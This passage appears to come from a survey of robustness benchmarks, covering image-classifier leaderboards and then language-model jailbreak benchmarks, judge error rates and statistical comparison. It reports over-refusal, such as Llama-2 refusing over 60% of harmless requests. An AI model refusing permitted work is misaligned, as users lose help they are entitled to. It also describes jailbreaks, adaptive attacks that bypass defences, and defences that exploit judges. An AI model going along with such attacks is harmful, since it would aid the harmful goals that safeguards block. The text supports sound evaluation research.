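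Network design matters more when teams may not add training images. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) traces the record without added images from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 53.08% with TRADES, 57.20% in 2020 and 60.07% with better augmentation. Huang's redesigned residual network then reached 61.10%, with 147 million weights compared with 267 million in a WideResNet-70-16. This gain of about one point is larger than that from the redesign in the table above, but smaller than the gains from added images.

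Further progress with the same approach would take a great deal of computation. According to Wang, training Bartoldson and colleagues' best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson's team fitted scaling laws, formulas for predicting robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount of data, and predicted that accuracy would level off at about 90%. From a test with human volunteers, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because the attack had altered some pictures so much that they no longer clearly showed the original class. If that is right, 100% is not a sensible target at 8/255. The 90% prediction is uncertain because it is so far above any measured score, and the human test was small.

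### Sampling error and adjacent ranks

The 10,000 test images are a sample of all the pictures the network might have to classify. A different sample would give a slightly different score. If a model's true robust accuracy is p and the test has n images, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For p = 0.7 and n = 10,000, the standard error is √(0.21/10,000) = 0.0046, or 0.46 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval is about 0.9 points either way. This interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of images, not adversarial examples that the attack missed.

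Two models near 70% robust accuracy each have a standard error of about 0.46 points. If each had been tested on its own independent sample, the standard error of the gap between them would be √2 × 0.46 = 0.65 points, and the gap would have to exceed about 1.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. Among the top 20 models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the median gap between neighbours is 0.46 points and only one of the 19 gaps exceeds 1.3 points, so by this standard almost no adjacent ranks are distinguishable. The first model's 3.02-point lead over the fifth is well above the threshold.

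All the models are tested on the same n images, however, so a paired comparison is more precise. An unusually hard sample lowers both models' scores, so it has little effect on the gap between them. Let b be the number of images that only model A classifies correctly under attack, and c the number that only model B does. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately √(b + c)/n, so images on which the models agree do not add to the error.

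Suppose model A scores 70.0% and model B 69.5%, a gap of 50 images. The table shows two ways this could happen. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the models were equally robust.

| Models disagree on | Only A correct | Only B correct | Standard error of the gap, points | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 images | 250 | 200 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
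| 2,000 images | 1,025 | 975 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The lead is probably real in the first case but could easily be chance in the second, though the leaderboard totals are the same in both. RobustBench publishes only totals, but anyone can download the models in its Zoo and count the disagreements. Counting them would be most useful for closely related networks, which are likely to fail on many of the same images.

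The last column uses McNemar's test, which gives the probability that coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses the exact version to compare attacks that change only a few pixels. Across several CIFAR-10 models, its new attack, GRS, broke 455 images that an existing combination of attacks missed, while the combination broke 263 that GRS missed, giving a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹³. On four robust ImageNet models, the counts were 90 and 60, with a probability of 0.018. If the same images were used for several models, the pooled results are not fully independent, so these probabilities are somewhat too small, which hardly matters for the CIFAR-10 result but could matter for the ImageNet one.

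### What a ranking by robust accuracy hides

RobustBench shows clean accuracy but does not use it for ranking. The sixth CIFAR-10 model, MixedNUTS, combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 93.68% and 73.71% for the first model. Which is better depends on how often attacks happen. If a share q of the inputs comes from an attacker, the overall accuracy is

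(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

The two models make equally many mistakes when 1.51(1 − q) = 4.00q, so when q is about 27%. If a smaller share of inputs are attacks, the sixth model makes fewer mistakes. By the same calculation, an undefended WideResNet-28-10, with 94.78% clean accuracy, makes fewer mistakes than the first model if less than 1.5% of inputs are attacks. These comparisons treat all mistakes as equally bad, but someone who runs a security system may reasonably care far more about the mistakes an attacker causes.

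### Tuning a defence to AutoAttack

RobustBench's documentation warns of "potential overadaptation of new defenses to AutoAttack", a risk whenever researchers keep whichever design scores best on a fixed test.

Some of the resulting error is luck. Suppose a team trains ten equally robust versions of a network, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The team will publish the best of the ten, which will score about 0.3 points above the average. That margin is about as large as some gaps between adjacent ranks.

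A larger error can arise if the search favours models on which AutoAttack works badly. Even standard training methods may carry this risk. Talluri cites a 2025 paper in which Li and colleagues found that TRADES can mask gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and weights given to robustness. A team that tries many settings and keeps the highest-scoring model might unknowingly select one with masked gradients.

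On RobustBench, the five CIFAR-10 models that lost the most accuracy to attacks outside AutoAttack all have an unusual component: two contain the MeanSparse operation, one mixes two networks, one has a neural differential equation and one uses k-winners-take-all. The ordinary adversarially trained networks that faced MultiTargeted lost very little, but that attack was not designed for any particular defence, so it was a milder test than some of the attacks on the other five. Even so, these results suggest that AutoAttack's score is more reliable for a plain network than for one with an added component.

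### The effect of shortening AutoAttack

AutoAttack takes a lot of computation on large networks, so some papers run a reduced version. Wang left out FAB, cut the steps from 100 to 40, and used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. The first two changes come from Bartoldson and colleagues' code. Wang estimates that the shortened test gives scores about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench.

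The published figures only partly support this. The table compares Wang's results for seven existing models with the leaderboard's AutoAttack results. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and defence | Clean, all images | Clean, Wang's sample | AutoAttack, full | AutoAttack, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 93.7 | 73.71 | 74.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Better Diffusion Models | 93.25 | 93.4 | 70.69 | 71.3 |
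| CIFAR-10, Decoupled KL loss | 92.16 | 92.9 | 67.73 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-10, LAS-AT | 85.66 | 85.3 | 57.61 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Better Diffusion Models | 75.22 | 73.6 | 42.67 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-100, Decoupled KL loss | 73.85 | 73.1 | 39.18 | 38.6 |
| CIFAR-100, LAS-AT | 67.31 | 65.9 | 31.91 | 31.5 |

Three of the four CIFAR-10 scores are higher by 0.4 to 0.6 points, but two of the three CIFAR-100 scores are lower. A weaker attack should not lower a model's score on the same images, so the lower scores must come from the choice of images. All three clean accuracies, measured without an attack, are also lower on the CIFAR-100 sample, which confirms this. With only 2,500 of the 10,000 images, a score near 70% will typically differ from the full result by about 0.8 points. That is more than the effect Wang was estimating, so these figures cannot show how much the shorter attack matters.

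The shortened test is fairer for comparisons within Wang's paper, where every model is tested on the same images. Wang's defence replaces a network's last layer with one that compares the image's features with a reference point for each class and picks the class with the nearest point. On Bartoldson and colleagues' network, this raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

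The gain of 2.3 points is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, but it may still reflect a weaker attack. The reference points depend partly on the old layer's predictions for all the images in the batch, so a small change to one image can shift them abruptly. Wang acknowledges that this masks gradients, and therefore attacks the original network and a smoothed version of the defence, tests the resulting images on the real defence, and adds Square Attack. These precautions are sensible, but Wang also invented the defence. MeanSparse appeared to improve this network too, until someone tried another attack, so the 76.4% needs an independent adaptive evaluation before it can count as a new record.

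### Are the altered images too easy to detect?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Lorenz and colleagues argued that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are so strong that even simple detectors can recognise nearly all the altered images. A real system could reject these images before they reached the classifier, so a low robust accuracy might exaggerate the danger. The researchers also found that detection became easier at higher resolutions, so results on CIFAR-10's tiny images may be a poor guide to practice.

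The main reply is that a detector is part of the defence, so the attacker must be allowed to adapt to it. AutoAttack tries only to change the classifier's answer. It has no reason to avoid patterns that a detector looks for, just as a burglar who does not know about an alarm has no reason to avoid it. Against a classifier f with a detector g, an attacker needs a change δ within the budget for which

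argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y and g(x + δ) = accept.

Suppose AutoAttack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 images, and a detector catches 29 of the 30 altered images. The combined system appears to have 99% robust accuracy. If an attacker who takes the detector into account can find adversarial examples that it accepts for 20 images, the true figure is at most 80%. The detector helps, but much less than the first test suggested. The difference can be larger: Tramèr and colleagues' strongest attack evaded the detector from The Odds are Odd every time.

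Adding a detector also changes what counts as a success, because the calculation above treats every rejected image as a success for the defender. That suits a login system, which can ask the user to try again, but not a car that has to recognise a road sign immediately. A fair score would also include how many unaltered images the detector rejects.

Easy detection doesn't make the test meaningless, as the reply explains, but part of the objection still holds. A real attacker may not be free to change every pixel by eight levels, and may be able to do things that the budget forbids. How useful a high rank at 8/255 is in practice therefore depends on how closely the tested threat resembles the real one.

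### Attacks outside the training budget

Most of the leading CIFAR-10 networks were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of about the same size as those in the test. MultiRobustBench and OODRobustBench also evaluate networks against other kinds of attack, and OODRobustBench includes test images from a different source.

MultiRobustBench tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 tests per model. Talluri reports that average robustness had improved across these attacks, but that in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing. With ten classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time, whatever the attacker does. A network can do worse because the attacker can use the network's scores to steer it towards a wrong answer.

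The worst case over 20 strengths mostly reflects the greatest strength, where an attack may change an image far more than 8/255 allows. It shows that none of the models is robust to every attack in the set, but it does not show that they fail against modest changes of an unfamiliar kind.

Liu and colleagues' experiment on 20 network designs gives more direct evidence because it used one fixed budget for each of three norms. The transformer PVTv2 was less robust than the ResNet under ℓ∞ but much more robust in the worst case over the three norms, so a leaderboard for ℓ∞ alone would have ranked the ResNet higher. Talluri also reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness for leading models tested under several norms.

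OODRobustBench, which covers several hundred models, gives more support to leaderboard ranks. Robust accuracy fell sharply on new kinds of images and attacks, but models that did better on the standard test generally did better on the new ones too. Such a trend can hold across hundreds of models of very different quality even when two particular designs swap places. A large lead on the standard leaderboard is therefore some evidence of a lead on other tests, but a small lead is of little use for predicting how two models would compare under another threat model.

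## Do language-model benchmarks separate attacks from defences in the same way?

An attack on an image classifier is easy to score, because the model either gives the correct class or does not. A language model writes text instead, and attackers usually try to make it help with something its developer trained it to refuse, such as fraud. A successful attempt is called a jailbreak. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful response. Benchmarks still compare attacks and models in a table, but each result also depends on who decides which responses are harmful.

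### Unlimited inputs

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define a jailbreak as a prompt P for which

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = true,

where G is the attacker's harmful goal and LLM(P) is the model's response. P can be any text of any length, with no set Δ to limit it, and a judge's opinion replaces the correct class.

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the limit on changes to the input disappeared. An image's correct label depends on its content, so turning a cat into a dog is not an interesting attack, and restricting changes to a small norm ball keeps the content the same. Some language-model responses are harmful whatever the prompt, so a similar limit on prompts would serve no purpose. But without one, researchers lack a common set of inputs on which to compare defences. It is also unclear what should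 count as an attack, because a user can get a harmful response by supplying harmful text and having the model repeat it, which reveals no new weakness.

Searching for attacks is also harder because text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker cannot change it slightly along a gradient as PGD does with pixels. Rando and colleagues note that human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods, whereas automated attacks on image classifiers had long outperformed people. A low success rate for automated attacks is therefore weak evidence that a language model is robust.

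### The judge's errors

Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. This adds a third component to evaluate, alongside the attack and the defence. A false positive is a harmless response that the judge marks as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. If the true success rate is a, the measured rate is

a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR,

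where FPR is the share of harmless responses that the judge marks as harmful and FNR is the share of harmful responses that it misses.

Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 300 responses, taking the majority vote of three experts as correct. They chose Llama-3-70B, which had a false positive rate (FPR) of 11.6% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 5.5%. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 of 100 requests. This judge would correctly identify nine or ten of the successes and misclassify about ten of the 90 failures, so the measured success rate would be about 20%, twice the true rate. The table applies the formula to five of the judges, with all figures in per cent.

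| Judge | FPR | FNR | Measured if the true rate is 10 | Measured if the true rate is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 64.2 | 9.1 | 67 | 88 |
| HarmBench classifier | 26.8 | 12.7 | 33 | 81 |
| Llama Guard | 9.0 | 60.9 | 12 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 18 | 83 |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.6 | 5.5 | 20 | 86 |

Results from different judges are therefore not comparable. A single judge would still rank models correctly if its error rates were the same for all of them, because the measured rate would rise with the true one. The ranking can be wrong when the judge makes more mistakes on some models or attacks than on others.

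Judges can overstate or understate an attack's success rate. In *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that accept audio, people checked the judge's verdicts on 500 responses. The judge had wrongly flagged 43 harmless responses and missed three harmful ones, so it counted 226 successes (45.2%) instead of 186 (37.2%). In all 43 cases, the model had refused and then said something harmless on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous. In a similar check of 270 responses for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge had missed 26 harmful responses and wrongly flagged ten harmless ones, which understated the success rate by about six percentage points.

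To examine how these errors vary, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attacks on four models and had people label 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful, although its text gives 22% as the harmless share. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did little better than guessing. Without any attack, the HarmBench classifier was correct on about 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's.

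The comparison with a coin flip applies only to responses that a judge had already flagged, which excludes mostly easy cases such as clear refusals. But false positives matter more when an attack makes many attempts, because evaluators usually count a success as soon as the judge flags one response. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, 1,000 failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one apparent success. In one of the paper's comparisons, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest measured success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. This correction can only lower a score, since it ignores harmful responses that the judge missed.

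Using several judges does not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same wrong judgement. *GuidedBench* (Huang et al., 2026) gave evaluators detailed guidelines for each question, which reduced the variance between them by at least 76%. Lower variance makes results easier to reproduce but does not ensure that they are correct.

The choice of judge can also favour a particular defence. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence may score almost perfectly if it filters responses with a model similar to the judge. The filter removes responses the judge would flag, but both may miss the same harmful ones.

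### HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to replace at least nine different test procedures they had found in earlier papers. With some older scoring methods, changing how much text the model generated could alter the success rate by up to 30%.

HarmBench fixes this length and a list of 510 harmful requests, called behaviours. Researchers may use 100 of them to develop their methods and must keep the other 410 for testing. An attack generates prompts for each behaviour, the model responds, and the same classifier judges every response. For most behaviours, a response counts as harmful if it is a clear attempt to comply, even an unsuccessful one, so that a model is not rated safe merely because it is incompetent.

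HarmBench uses one classifier for development and another for testing, to discourage methods that exploit the judge. The separation is only partial, because the development classifier also made 26 of the test classifier's 41 errors on hand-labelled responses.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. They used the same behaviours and judge throughout, so readers can compare attacks on the same model, and models under the same attacks. No attack worked well on every model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. The paper ranks models by their average over attacks, which can hide a serious weakness, as it did in the image competitions. Its own defence, R2D2, is a form of adversarial training. The attack used in that training succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B. But R2D2 came only third on average because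 it helped less against dissimilar attacks.

HarmBench gives some evidence about model size but little about architecture. Although it found no clear relation between size and robustness within six model families, robustness differed widely between families. Mazeika and colleagues attribute those differences to training, but the families can also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

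The main comparison covers only defences built into the model. Mazeika and colleagues left out external filters because each would need its own adaptive attack. RobustBench restricts entries for a similar reason.

### JailbreakBench

JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, about a quarter of them from HarmBench and an earlier competition. It stores the prompts each attack produced, the responses and the judge's decisions, so other researchers can check a result without rerunning the attack. Submissions may not use the benchmark's own judge.

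Chao and colleagues report attacks and defences in separate tables. The attack table gives success rates on four undefended models and, for some attacks, the average number of queries. On Vicuna, one of these models, the attacks with the highest success rates included one that averaged two queries and another that used 256,000. The comparison does not hold computing budgets equal, because the figure of two excludes queries spent preparing the attack and attackers may choose any settings.

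The defence table reuses prompts that worked on the undefended model. One attack succeeded on 89% of behaviours on undefended Vicuna. Its success rate was 88% with a filter for improbable text, 68% with a defence that randomly alters copies of the prompt, and 24% with one that deletes parts of the prompt and checks what remains. DEEPSEC's designers had called a similar test white-box, but Chao and colleagues state that their figures are only a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve. They also accept new attacks designed for a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions in material that a model reads).

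### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Defences can cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, much as they can reduce an image classifier's accuracy on clean images. JailbreakBench pairs each harmful behaviour with a harmless request on the same subject. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business plan with one about businesses that misused donations.

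Without added defences, Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests and Llama-2 refused more than 60%. Two of the four attacks never succeeded on Llama-2 and a third succeeded only 3% of the time, but some of this apparent robustness may come from refusing too many requests. JailbreakBench flags a model only if it refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests, so it does not flag Llama-2.

A model that refuses more requests is not necessarily safer. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) across 21 models between over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, and compliance with harmful ones. Over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and the model with the highest rate still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. This comparison between models does not rule out a trade-off within one model. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting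 Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes an earlier defence that made models refuse more harmful requests but often many more harmless ones too.

Combining safety and over-refusal into one score can hide over-refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) uses the plain average of a safety score and an over-refusal score. If both are failure rates, a model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything each score 50%. Separate scores are more useful, although they depend on the requests chosen. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) explains that the main over-refusal tests score each request on its own, so they cannot show whether a small change in wording would turn an answer into a refusal.

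### Are the 2024 benchmarks still useful?

HarmBench seems to get little maintenance. *Expanding HarmBench* (2025), a forum post, reports that a member of the HarmBench team said they planned no follow-up. *HarmBench by centerforaisafety*, an undated page on the software-tracking site SourcePulse, lists the last code change as a year earlier. HarmBench's behaviours are still in use, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* drew its 100 requests from them.

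JailbreakBench's website still calls the benchmark version 0. Stanford AIMS's database entry, *JailbreakBench*, lists it as saturated, which normally means that scores are too close to the limit to distinguish between systems. Both benchmarks' published results cover models from 2024 or earlier, so they are of little use for judging the models people use in 2026. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) add in *Jailbreak Foundry* that a fixed collection of attacks becomes more outdated as new ones appear.

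The choice of requests also affects the score. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found in *ClearHarm* that attacks succeeded less often on unambiguously harmful questions than on the questions in several older test sets. A lower success rate on a new benchmark therefore may not mean that models have improved.

Among newer leaderboards, Beijing-AISI's *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard* still has separate views for models, attacks and defences. FAR.AI, a research organisation, instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies this measure to four leading models under identical conditions. Models can be compared by this cost even when a determined attacker eventually breaks all of them.

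### Comparing versions of one system

An old test set can still show whether an update has made a system worse, provided that the prompts, settings and judge stay the same. Suppose 12 of 100 stored prompts work on the old version of a model and five work on the new one. The new version blocks eight of the original 12 but lets through one that the old version blocked. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time (McNemar's test), so even a small test set can reveal a difference. Developers can also rerun the test after every update, whereas creating a new adaptive attack each time would be difficult.

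But the test cannot show that the new version is harder to attack, because the stored prompts succeeded against older systems and the developer may have trained the new version to refuse them. In JailbreakBench, for example, one widely known prompt worked on 90% of behaviours on Vicuna but none on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had blocked it. A different attack still succeeded on 93% of behaviours on GPT-3.5 and 78% on GPT-4.

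Rando and colleagues argue that the worst-case robustness of newer models has barely improved, though they accept that these models may be harder to attack on average. They recommend measuring scientific progress on narrower, precisely defined problems, like those that ℓp budgets defined for images. They also discuss the objection that real attackers face no such limits, so the harder, unrestricted problem may be the right one to study. A fixed prompt set avoids having to define every possible attack, but its result applies only to those prompts.

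Even that result can be wrong if the update changes how the model words its refusals. A version that explains why a request is dangerous could trigger the false positives found in *SARSteer* and appear less safe than one that refuses in a single sentence. Before comparing the two scores, an evaluator should have people check samples of both versions' responses, including some that the judge marked as safe.
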